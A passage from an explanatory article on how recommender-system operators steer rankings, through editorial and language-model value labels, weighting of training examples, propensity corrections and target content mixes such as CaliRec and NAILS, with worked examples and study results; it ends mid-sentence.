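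Swedish Radio has its local newsrooms rate stories, partly to avoid a bias towards the big cities. It also wants all 26 local stations to apply a common standard, as Zachrison says in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*. These aims conflict, since a common standard is useful only if it sometimes overrules local opinion. Editors who dislike the resulting order can change a story's ratings. This lets them correct a first impression, but it also lets them adjust a rating just to put the story where they want it, and the stored ratings would not show which they had done.

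The rating scales also distinguished between stories less than planned. Zachrison reports that editors rated most items "standard". When most stories have the same magnitude, their order depends more on the other ratings and the time of publication, so the editors' judgement of importance affects it less than the design suggests.

The published evidence on listening is limited. The Fix reports that, among 32,600 clips, those with both high news value and high public-service value had 30 to 40 per cent more listening. This figure cannot show that listeners prefer public-service journalism, because the system puts highly rated clips near the top, where more people hear them, and editors may give high ratings to stories they expect to be popular.

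The clearest effects were on the journalists. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnographic study with fieldwork from 2018 to 2023, found that reporters spent less time at their desks and worked more with sounds that conveyed a place. It attributes the system's main effects on the organisation to the rating scheme, which rewarded certain kinds of work, rather than to the sorting. Managers could also use data from the scheme to monitor the newsroom and intervene, as *Managing Public Service*, an earlier study of the same project, also describes. So a label that producers can see can change what they make, even if it has only a modest effect on the ranking. Some of the changes were not distinctively public-service ones. According to *Spellistejournalistik*, managers encouraged shorter, punchier clips with appealing background sound because they pictured a distracted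 online listener.

### Nineteen values and a set of sliders

A language model can rate far more items than a newsroom can. yepnews' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* describes a project in which several European public broadcasters use a language model to help editors find articles that match values such as cross-border relevance and diversity of voices. Researchers have also used language models to rerank social media feeds, focusing at first mostly on political attitudes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) use a much broader list of values and let each user decide which ones count.

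The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for values that people in all societies would recognise. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1992 study of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, which identified ten values. A 2012 revision divided these into 19. The table uses the plain names that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed to users.

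| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, share a motivation, while values on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thoughts, tend to conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose this list because a feed has limited room, so promoting some values means demoting others.

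They give GPT-4o a post's text, images and links, along with the 19 definitions and two examples that the researchers labelled by hand. The model returns a whole number from 0 to 6 for each value, where 6 means that the post strongly expresses it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the post's score is

$$\text{score} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_{19} v_{19}$$

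where *v* is the model's label and *w* the user's weight. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and wealth to −1. A post about a charity gala, with 5 for caring and 4 for wealth, scores 5 − 4 = 1. A friend's news of a promotion, with 6 for achievement, scores 3 and ranks higher.

A label of 0 covers both posts that have nothing to do with a value and posts that contradict it, so even when a user asks for more tolerance, an intolerant post scores the same on tolerance as a photo of lunch. Because the terms are added together, a post that weakly expresses five favoured values, at 2 each, scores higher than one that expresses a single favoured value as strongly as possible.

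The researchers tested whether people could recognise value-based ranking in their own feeds. In March 2025, 141 X users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected posts from their main feeds, and filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each of four rounds used a fresh sample of about 270 posts from the person's feed. Participants saw two unlabelled lists of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100 per cent for power, which came up only four times, to 47 per cent for respect.

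In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. They recognised their own feeds in 63.4 per cent of rounds overall. The rate was 72.6 per cent for those who had moved one slider and 61.5 per cent for those who had moved more. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the data, and their planned test for a steady decline with each additional slider found no significant effect. The drop is still plausible, because a feed that serves several values at once has less of each.

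Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the settings tended to match the values in their questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.39. The order of their new feeds had almost nothing in common with X's. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.06, meaning that about 53 per cent of pairs of posts stayed in the same order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see, which goes somewhat too far, since sorting by almost any unrelated property would give a τ near zero. They also found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's feeds. This fits the complaint that ranking for engagement favours individual enjoyment, though people may just post more about such things.

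People can recognise a feed without preferring it. Each study lasted one session, so neither shows whether people would keep using such a feed or be better off with it. The sliders could also only rearrange posts that X had already selected. The researchers suggest that a system could instead learn the weights from past behaviour. This would spare users the effort of setting them, but bring back the problem of inferring what people value from what they do.

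Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer a longer list in *Alexandria*, with 78 values from the research literature, each with its own language-model classifier. Their browser extension reranks the user's X feed as they scroll. They conclude from studies with 12 and 257 people that users' needs are diverse enough to require a large list. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that the list does not represent which values conflict. A longer list lets people say more exactly what they want, but the slider study suggests that they will find it harder to see the effect of their choices once they choose several values.

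### Whose reading becomes the label

All of this assumes that a post expresses a value to some definite degree. Epstein and colleagues tested that assumption by having 1,079 people in the United States rate 30 posts each, out of 5,211 taken from the feeds of 281 X users. A typical post had six raters. All raters first trained on what the values mean and had to pass a short test.

For each post, the researchers used rank correlation to compare how two raters had ordered the 19 values by strength. A correlation of 1 means the orders were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated.

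| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after further training on average ratings | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These numbers are low partly because the measure heavily penalizes small disagreements. If two people each see one faint value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither sees any values, the measure is undefined and the post is excluded. The comparison between rows is more informative, and shows that people agreed less with the standard model than with a random stranger.

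Jahanbakhsh and colleagues judged GPT-4o more favourably, using ratings from the same project. On the scale of 0 to 6, the model's ratings differed from the consensus by an average of 0.95, compared with 1.07 for an individual person. But most ratings are close to zero, so a model that answered 0 every time would probably also have had an average error below 1. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o identifies values as people do.

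Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, wealth and societal security, readers who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Readers also noticed different aspects of the same post. In a post about a solar storm, one reader saw care for others in the decision to share a warning, while another saw the beauty of nature. Everyone agreed that a post saying not all disabilities are visible expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance.

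An operator who wants one label per post has to resolve such disagreements, for example by averaging the ratings. Suppose six people rate the disability post for humility, two giving it 6 and four giving it 0. The mean is 2, a rating that none of them gave. If all six rate another post 3, its label is 3, and a user who asks for more humility will see that post first. This order matches the ratings of the four people who saw no humility in the disability post but reverses those of the two who saw a great deal.

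The penalty in the training loss can do the same thing without anyone calculating an average. If a model has to give one prediction ŷ for all six ratings, then

$$\text{squared penalty: } 2(\hat{y}-6)^2 + 4\hat{y}^2 \;\text{ is lowest at } \hat{y} = 2$$

$$\text{absolute penalty: } 2\,|\hat{y}-6| + 4\,|\hat{y}| \;\text{ is lowest at } \hat{y} = 0$$

The squared penalty keeps the minority reading as a weak signal, while the absolute penalty removes it, as a majority vote would, so the post looks exactly like one in which nobody saw any humility. Engineers usually choose between these penalties on technical grounds.

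A minority reading may also never reach the data. If one user in ten would read a post a certain way, the chance that six random raters include no such person is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Training only on posts that raters agree about removes more of these readings. Epstein and colleagues trained the improved GPT-4o on the 600 posts with the highest agreement out of a sample of 1,000, which left out the most disputed posts. This makes sense for a model of the consensus, and the resulting labels matched individuals about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. But the labels still represent a typical reader, so someone who reads posts differently gets a feed sorted by other people's perceptions.

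Epstein and colleagues address this by predicting each person's reading separately. They had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and picked the 25 questions on which differences between answers were most informative. A new user answers those questions, and a second model combines the answers with the consensus labels to predict how that user would rate any other post. This raised the average correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, with larger gains for men and for Republicans. The gain is modest, and the method again requires a questionnaire, though each user completes it only once. None of the 25 questions covers humility, one of the values on which people disagreed most.

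## Giving some examples and items more weight in training

After choosing the labels, engineers can still decide how much each training example counts. They use weights to treat a click as stronger evidence than the lack of one, to correct for how rarely users saw some items, and to improve results for users or creators whom the system serves badly. The same weights can reorder a feed or leave it unchanged, depending on the loss and the size of the model.

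### One set of weights, three results

The effect of a weight *w* in the loss is easiest to see in an idealized model that can make a separate prediction for each pair of user and video and has enough data to find the best one. Suppose a user would finish a certain video with probability *p*, and the model predicts ŷ. The penalty is −log ŷ if the user finishes the video and −log(1 − ŷ) if not.

If the operator puts an item weight on all of the video's examples, finished or not, the average cost is

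$$w\,[-p \log \hat{y} - (1-p)\log(1-\hat{y})]$$

The weight multiplies the whole expression, so its lowest point stays at ŷ = *p*. Tripling the weight of documentaries makes every mistake about them count three times as much, but doesn't change the best prediction.

The weights matter only if the model is too small to fit all the training data. Suppose a model must make the same prediction for a clip that 60 per cent of viewers finish and a documentary that 20 per cent finish. With equal weights and the squared penalty, it predicts 0.4 for both. If documentaries weigh three times as much, it predicts 0.3. The documentary's prediction is now more accurate but also lower, so giving an item extra weight doesn't necessarily bring it more exposure.

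A weight on the positive examples alone works differently. The average cost becomes

$$-wp \log \hat{y} - (1-p)\log(1-\hat{y}), \quad \text{which is lowest at} \quad \hat{y} = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With *p* = 0.10 and *w* = 3, the prediction is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. The model learns as if each finished view had happened three times. Giving all positive examples this same weight raises every prediction without changing the order of the videos. The order can change if the weight depends on the item, as it did in the first section when an eightfold weight moved the ten-minute lecture above the clip.

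In a softmax loss, items compete. For each choice in the log, the model divides a total probability of 1 among all the items, and the penalty is −log of the share it gave to the item the user chose. If item *i* accounts for a share *pᵢ* of choices and has weight *wᵢ*, the average cost is −Σ *wᵢpᵢ* log *qᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the predicted share. At the lowest point, *wᵢpᵢ*/*qᵢ* must be equal for all items, because otherwise the model could reduce the cost by moving some probability from one item to another. Since the shares add up to 1,

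$$q_i = \frac{w_i p_i}{\sum_j w_j p_j}$$

The table applies weights of 1, 1 and 3 to a comedy, a news clip and a documentary.

| Loss | Comedy | News | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Separate predictions, weights on all examples | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Separate predictions, weights on positive examples | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

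The documentary has a weight of 3 in each of the last three rows. The weight has no effect in the first of these rows, but in the softmax row it brings the documentary level with the news. To work out what an operator has favoured, one therefore needs to know the weights, the examples they apply to and the loss they are used in.

### Clicks and missing clicks

When engineers train on implicit feedback, they commonly give less weight to items a user has never touched, as Rendle describes. Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, write the usual rule as

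$$W_{ui} = (\alpha - 1)X_{ui} + 1$$

where *X* is 1 if user *u* has interacted with item *i* and 0 otherwise. An interaction has weight α and everything else has weight 1. These are called confidence weights.

Ayoub and colleagues, several of whom work at Netflix, tested whether the weights help. Their main models use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a list of numbers and predicts interest from how well the two lists match. Longer lists make the model more flexible. The researchers also tested a larger model that learns a separate link between every pair of items. The table shows recall on a dataset of 34 million interactions between 571,000 listeners and 41,000 songs. Recall is roughly the share of a listener's withheld songs that appear in the top 20 recommendations.

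| Model | Best weighted version | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers per listener and song | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| 100 numbers | 0.178 | 0.126 |
| 1,000 numbers | 0.268 | 0.189 |
| Separate link for every pair of songs | 0.277 | 0.284 |

Weighting helped all three factorisation models a lot, but the largest model did slightly better without it and outperformed all three. The pattern was less regular elsewhere. On Netflix film ratings, the factorisation model with 1,000 numbers already scored higher without weighting (0.318) than with it (0.292).

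Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the weights partly correct a side effect of the penalty most models place on large parameters. In matrix factorisation, this penalty pulls predictions towards zero, even for songs the listener played, where they should be high. Extra weight on those songs pulls the predictions back up. The result for the largest model also fits the derivation above, in which one weight shared by all positive examples cannot change the order of items in a flexible model.

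All these figures measure how well a model predicts interactions in the log. They don't measure whether listeners would prefer the weighted recommendations or how much the two sets of recommendations differed.

### Correcting for unequal exposure

Inverse propensity weighting, which can correct for who answers a questionnaire, can also correct for which items users see and rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. Doctors who give a drug mainly to patients likely to benefit will overestimate how well it works for everyone, and a film service will similarly overestimate how much users in general would like its films if people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

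The propensity *P* is the chance that the log contains a given user's rating of a given item. For *U* users and *I* items, the corrected loss is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

where δ is the penalty for the model's prediction. A rating with a propensity of 0.1 would turn up in one log out of ten, and it counts ten times when it does. On average it therefore counts once, since *P* × δ/*P* = δ. Averaged over all the logs that chance could have produced, the corrected loss equals the loss over every pair of user and item, including the pairs nobody observed.

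This works only if every propensity is above zero. If an app never shows a video to anyone, the video has no ratings to multiply. Rare observations also make the estimate unstable. Suppose 10,000 pairs each have a propensity of 0.001. The log should contain about ten of them, each counting as 1,000. By chance it may easily contain seven or 13, which changes the group's total influence by about 30 per cent. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to set a lower bound on the propensities. With a bound of 0.01, each observation in the example counts as only 100. The estimate is steadier, but the group now has a tenth of the influence it should have, so whoever sets the bound decides how much of the correction rarely seen items lose.

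Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings in which some users also rated items picked at random, which made a fair check possible. In the first, 15,400 Yahoo users had rated songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. The weights cut the average squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In the second, 290 people rated coats in a simulated online shop, and the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

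How they estimated the propensities may explain part of this difference. For the songs, they compared how common each star rating was among songs people chose to rate and among a small random sample of songs. People seldom rate songs they dislike, so each low rating received a large weight. Like a weight on positive examples, this shifts the predictions of even a perfectly flexible model. For the coats, the propensities depended on traits such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, but not on the rating. Those weights could only change which ratings a less flexible model fit most closely. The two data sets also differ in many other ways that could contribute to the difference in results.

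Most operators have no random ratings. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), researchers working with implicit feedback commonly assume that an item's propensity is a power of how often it appears in the log. If they use the square root, an item with a hundredth of the interactions gets ten times the weight. But an item can be rare because the app hid it or because people who saw it didn't want it, and this rule weights it as if the app hid it in both cases. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) warns that the method removes bias only when the propensities are right, and that how to check exposure propensities is an open problem. The 2025 paper still calls setting them a major challenge. Schnabel and colleagues are more optimistic because even poor estimates beat no correction in their simulations, but they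 had designed the bias themselves.

### Users and creators who lose out

A model that minimises its average error learns most from people with common tastes and long histories. To help other users, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023), in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning*, multiply each user's whole loss by a weight. They first train a model without weights and measure how accurate its recommendations are for each user. Then they train again, giving the highest weights to the users the first model served worst. In the strongest version, the worst-served user counts 80 times as much as the best-served one.

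They measured accuracy with a score that is higher when relevant items come near the top and reaches 1 for a perfect order. On film ratings from the research site MovieLens, the score of the worst-served of five user groups rose by 3.89 per cent, from 0.328 to 0.341. The best-served group lost 1.05 per cent and the next-best 0.32 per cent, while the average over all users rose slightly, from 0.553 to 0.558. The losses were small, but so was the improvement, since a contrast of 80 to 1 in the weights closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between the top and bottom groups. One would expect this from a weight that applies equally to all of a user's examples. On a beer-rating site, the worst-served group gained 3 per cent, but the overall score fell from 0.689 to 0.672.

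The results also depend on who counts as badly served. Li and colleagues tried another definition, which gave high weights to users whose histories had little in common with other people's. With the same contrast, recommendations for the worst-served MovieLens group became 0.67 per cent worse. Some people with unusual histories were apparently already getting good recommendations, so the extra weight on them was wasted.

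Operators can favour some creators by copying training examples instead of weighting them. A rating that appears twice in the training data has the same effect on the loss as one with weight 2. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and Marras, 2020) applies this method, called upsampling, to films directed by women. In one set of MovieLens data, these films made up 6.0 per cent of the catalogue but received 3.9 per cent of the interactions. A standard recommender gave them only 2.8 per cent of the exposure, widening the gap already in the data.

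Boratto and colleagues added interactions with women's films until these made up 6.0 per cent of the training data, which raised the films' exposure to 5.2 per cent. Exposure reached 5.8 per cent when they also added a penalty for any difference between women's share of the predicted interest and their share of the catalogue. Adding too many interactions gave women's films more exposure than their share of the catalogue.

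This had a much larger effect than the user weights, partly because the loss trained the model to rank a film the user had liked above one the user had not rated. Each copy therefore added another pair in which a woman's film should rank higher, much like giving a positive example more weight. The model was also small, with ten numbers for each user and ten for each film. In a fuller set of tests, copying real interactions lowered ranking accuracy on the films by 12 per cent, but copying them and adding the penalty raised it above the original level. On a set of online courses, copying alone made no significant difference to accuracy.

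### Videos on which the signals disagree

The weights described so far depend on who made an item, who used it or how often people saw it. In July 2026, Shao and colleagues published UAME, a method that instead gives more weight to cases where behavioural signals conflict, such as a shocking video that a viewer is likely to watch to the end but unlikely to like.

UAME starts from predictions that other models have made, such as a video's expected watch time and its chance of a like or a share. For any two videos, each of these predictions favours one or the other, and the ranker trains on all of these comparisons. It gives each video a score μ and an uncertainty σ², and calculates the chance that video *i* should rank above video *j* as

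$$P_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores differ by 1 and the uncertainties add up to 1, the chance is 84 per cent. If they add up to 4, it is 69 per cent. An extra term in the loss raises the uncertainty of videos whose rank varies widely from one signal to another. The weight of a pair then depends on its total uncertainty *U*, compared with the other pairs in the same batch of training data:

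$$w_{ij} = 2 \times \frac{U_{ij} - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}$$

The pair with the most uncertainty has a weight of 2, and the pair with the least drops out of the main loss altogether.

Shao and colleagues added UAME to two existing rankers in seven-day live tests. One of the rankers, EASQ, already learns from questionnaires. Each test group used 5 per cent of the main feed's traffic.

| Measure | Added to the standard ranker | Added to EASQ |
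|---|---|---|
| Long views | +1.614% | +1.126% |
| Likes | +0.939% | +1.349% |
| Watch time | +0.030% | +0.221% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.009% | +0.015% |

The live tests compared the whole method with the old rankers, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights. In an offline test, setting all the weights to 1 gave worse results, which suggests that the weights account for some of the gain.

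Questionnaire data gave further support. When Shao and colleagues added UAME to EASQ, the share of cases in which a satisfying video came first rose from 48.5 to 53.1 per cent. They also found that the order of videos based on the averaged signals tended to differ more from the order based on the questionnaires where UAME was more uncertain, with a correlation of 0.65. Conflict between signals is therefore a useful sign that behaviour may be misleading.

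UAME gives disputed pairs more weight in training, but it counts every signal equally and does not identify which one is right. If five of eight signals favour one video, the main loss for that pair is lowest when the ranker gives that video a 5/8 chance of being preferred, whatever the weight. Shao and colleagues' mathematical argument links uncertainty to error in the labels, under an assumption that their data support, but it does not prove that giving uncertain pairs more weight reduces that error.

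### When a network outgrows its weights

Weights can have almost no effect on a large neural network after long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each. They varied the weights so that one class counted up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

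By then the network labelled every training picture correctly. Weights determine which mistakes a model should avoid at the expense of making others, and there is no such trade-off when a model makes no mistakes on its training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a mathematical account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with consistent results.

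Weights can still determine what a network learns first. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, training eventually leads to the same result with or without the weights.

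The effect of a weight depends on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton point out that engineers usually adapt the language model BERT to a new task in three or four passes through the data, while the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights also kept some effect when they penalised large parameters or used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, but not when they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions even where weighting failed to, because it left the network fewer examples to fit.

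None of these tests used recommenders, whose data are different. Every picture in the experiment had one label, but a user may finish a football video on Monday and skip a nearly identical one on Tuesday. A model that cannot tell the two cases apart has to predict a probability, and a weight on positive examples will shift that probability. A ranker that learns continuously from new data, as Kuaishou's does, also has less chance to memorise old examples than a network that sees them 1,000 times. Weights therefore probably matter in most working recommenders, but the size of the effect is hard to predict from the weights. An operator can measure the effect by training the same model with and without the weights.

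### The reference behind a correction

Papers on weighting often describe it as removing a bias. In statistics, the standard weight for this purpose is a ratio, *q*/*p*, where *p* is how common a case is in the data and *q* is how common it ought to be. Developers can estimate *p* from the log, but they have to choose *q*.

Schnabel and colleagues count every pair of user and item equally, so a Finnish teenager's opinion of a lecture in Tamil matters as much as their opinion of a Finnish comedy. This is sensible for estimating what people think of the whole catalogue, but less suitable for picking the next ten videos, where mistakes about plausible candidates do more harm. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the choice of what to emphasize explicit by dividing a target policy's chance of recommending the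 item by the propensity. The correction then estimates how well that policy would do.

The past can also serve as a reference. In *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems*, de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2014) studied Viadeo, a professional network that suggested skills for users to add to their profiles. They tested two trivial algorithms, each of which recommended a fixed set of five skills to everyone. After two of Viadeo's campaigns, the score of the algorithm that recommended heavily promoted skills had risen by more than 25 per cent, while the score of the one that recommended skills Viadeo had not promoted had fallen by 33 per cent, although neither algorithm had changed. To steady the scores, the researchers weighted each skill in the test so that the mix of skills matched an earlier date. This removes the influence of the campaigns, but it would also remove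 a real change, such as thousands of users learning a new programming language.

The choice of reference can matter far more than the technique. The formula for weights on positive examples also gives the weight needed to raise women directors' share of interactions from 3.9 per cent to any higher share.

| Reference | Women's share | Weight on their interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions in the log | 3.9% | 1 |
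| Films in the catalogue | 6.0% | 1.6 |
| Equal shares for women and men | 50% | 25 |

Boratto and colleagues chose the catalogue as their reference, on the principle that a group's exposure should be proportional to what it contributes. They assume that the catalogue is a fair sample. If studios finance fewer films by women because of prejudice, a recommender that meets the 6 per cent target passes the effect of that prejudice on to viewers. An operator who corrects an incidental bias therefore also steers deliberately towards some reference, whether the catalogue, an earlier date or a mix of content the operator has chosen.

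## Moving recommendations toward a chosen mix of content

An operator can also state openly which mix of recommendations it wants, for example 20 per cent sport, 40 per cent politics and 40 per cent everything else. The system then adjusts its ranking to approach this target distribution. The target can come from each user's history, or the operator can set one mix for everybody.

### The user's past as the target

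Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, describes a Netflix-style service and a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Ten recommendations in the same proportions would include about three action films, but a system that maximises accuracy may include none. If the system knows only the user's taste in genres, always guessing romance is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing romance 70 per cent of the time and action 30 per cent is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. Knowing more about individual films may not help. In Steck's data, people played the top film in a genre about 2.1 times as often as the tenth, but this user is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film. If the top films of both genres are equally popular within their genres, the user is still more likely to choose the tenth romance than the top action film.

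Recommendations are calibrated, in Steck's sense, when their mix matches the mix in the user's history. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the target share of category *c* and *q*(*c*) its share of the list. A perfect match gives 0. For the user above, eight romances and two action films give 0.03, while ten romances give 1.13, because the measure heavily penalises a missing category. (It would be infinite if Steck did not mix 1 per cent of the target into the list's shares.)

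His re-ranking algorithm, which now goes by the name CaliRec, builds a list one film at a time. At each step it adds the film that most increases

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\text{sum of the films' predicted scores}) \;-\; \lambda\, D(p\,\|\,q)$$

A higher λ gives calibration more weight. On MovieLens film ratings, setting λ to 0.5 cut the average divergence of the top ten from 0.677 to 0.274, while recall fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. With λ at 0.99, the divergence fell to 0.054, but recall dropped to 0.090.

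A person's history may be a poor guide to what they want next. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) point out that past preferences may be out of date and that calibration can reduce variety for someone who has only watched one kind of film. Steck also saw this problem, and recommends blending the user's own mix with a uniform mix or the average of all users so that new genres can appear.

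The result also depends on where the categories begin and end. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports live tests on the streaming service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. The tests matched the popularity of recommended films to each user's history. When the top 5 per cent of films counted as highly popular, the click rate was 1.25 per cent higher than in the control group. When only the top 2.5 per cent counted, it was 4.18 per cent lower. Both differences were only marginally significant. Researchers usually count the top 20 per cent as highly popular, but at TV 2 this classed so many users as fans of popular films that fewer than 30 per cent of the test group would have seen any change in their recommendations.

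### One mix for everyone

An operator that wants people to see more of something than they have chosen so far cannot achieve this by calibrating recommendations to their past choices. Amazon Music had this problem with podcasts, which people play less often than songs. A ranker that learns from clicks therefore shows fewer podcasts, which then get even fewer clicks. Lichtenberg, Di Benedetto and Ruffini (2024), in *Ranking Across Different Content Types*, considered giving podcast clicks more weight but rejected the idea. It is hard to say how many song clicks a podcast click is worth, and harder still to predict how much exposure a given weight will produce as behaviour changes.

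They set the exposure directly. For each place in the list, their method draws a content type at random, using probabilities that the business side can set, and fills the place with the highest-scoring remaining item of that type. If podcasts have a probability of 0.2, they fill a fifth of the places on average, even after engineers retrain the model. In a live test, podcast listening time rose by 18.82 per cent and overall engagement by 2.23 per cent, and Amazon launched the method worldwide. Staff had placed some podcasts by hand on the control group's page, so the test compares two ways of promoting podcasts and does not measure the effect of promotion itself.

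A fixed mix gives podcast fans and people who never listen to podcasts the same share of them. A fan whose page was half podcasts would now get a page that is one-fifth podcasts. Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest keeping the original ranking whenever it already contains enough podcasts, which makes the target a minimum.

Spotify adapts the mix of music and podcasts to the situation. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to pick the mix most likely to lead to a stream, given the user's habits, device and time of day. In a live test, it raised the rate at which people streamed the podcasts they were shown by 36.6 per cent and total listening by 1.28 per cent, compared with Steck's calibration based on the last 90 days of listening. Spotify has used the system since March 2025. Because the network chooses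 whichever mix it predicts will get the most streams, the target is now a prediction of engagement and no longer reflects a decision about what the page should contain.

### How NAILS works

Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, let an operator set one mix for a whole audience while the ranking stays personal. They presented the method, NAILS, at a conference in September 2025 and posted the paper openly in July 2026. It starts from a joint model of categories *c*, items *i* and users *u*:

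$$p(c,i,u) = p(c\mid i)\;p(i\mid u)\;p(u)$$

If each article belongs to one category, the first factor, *p*(*c* | *i*), is 1 for that category and 0 for the rest. The middle factor is the trained recommender's prediction of how likely user *u* is to pick item *i*, and the last is that user's share of the audience. Summing the product over all users and items gives each category's current share, *p*(*c*).

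The operator replaces the current shares with target shares, marked with a tilde:

$$\tilde p(c,i,u) = p(i,u\mid c)\;\tilde p(c)$$

This step assumes that *p*(*i*, *u* | *c*), the way each category's reading divides among users and articles, does not change. If one fan accounts for a thousandth of all sport reading, the fan still does so after sport has shrunk by half. From this assumption it follows that

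$$\tilde p(i\mid u) = \frac{f_i\; p(i\mid u)}{\sum_j f_j\; p(j\mid u)}, \qquad f_i = \frac{\text{target share of the item's category}}{\text{current share of the item's category}}$$

An item that belongs to several categories gets a weighted average of their factors. The formula has the same form as the one for item weights in a softmax loss, but NAILS applies the factor to the predictions of a trained model. The operator can therefore change the target without retraining, and the factor's effect can't fade during long training as a sample weight's can.

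Suppose a news site wants to halve its share of sport and double its share of politics. The table shows two readers who make up equal parts of its audience.

| | Sport | Politics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current share | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Target share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Factor | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sports fan, before | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sports fan, after | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Politics reader, before | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
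| Politics reader, after | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.417 |

For the sports fan, multiplying by the factors gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives the new shares. All sport articles get the same factor, so the fan's favourite still ranks above the other sport articles. The fan still gets half as much politics as the politics reader. Someone with almost no predicted interest in politics would still see almost none, which may disappoint an editor who wanted to reach that person.

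The new shares for the two readers average 0.229, 0.375 and 0.396, which is close to the target. They would match it exactly if the sports fan made up 40 per cent of the audience and the politics reader 60 per cent. A site can't replace its readers, so Kruse and colleagues keep the audience as it is and accept an approximation. In this example, repeating the correction with the new shares would close most of the gap, giving averages of 0.204, 0.397 and 0.400.

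A mixing parameter λ sets the strength of the change:

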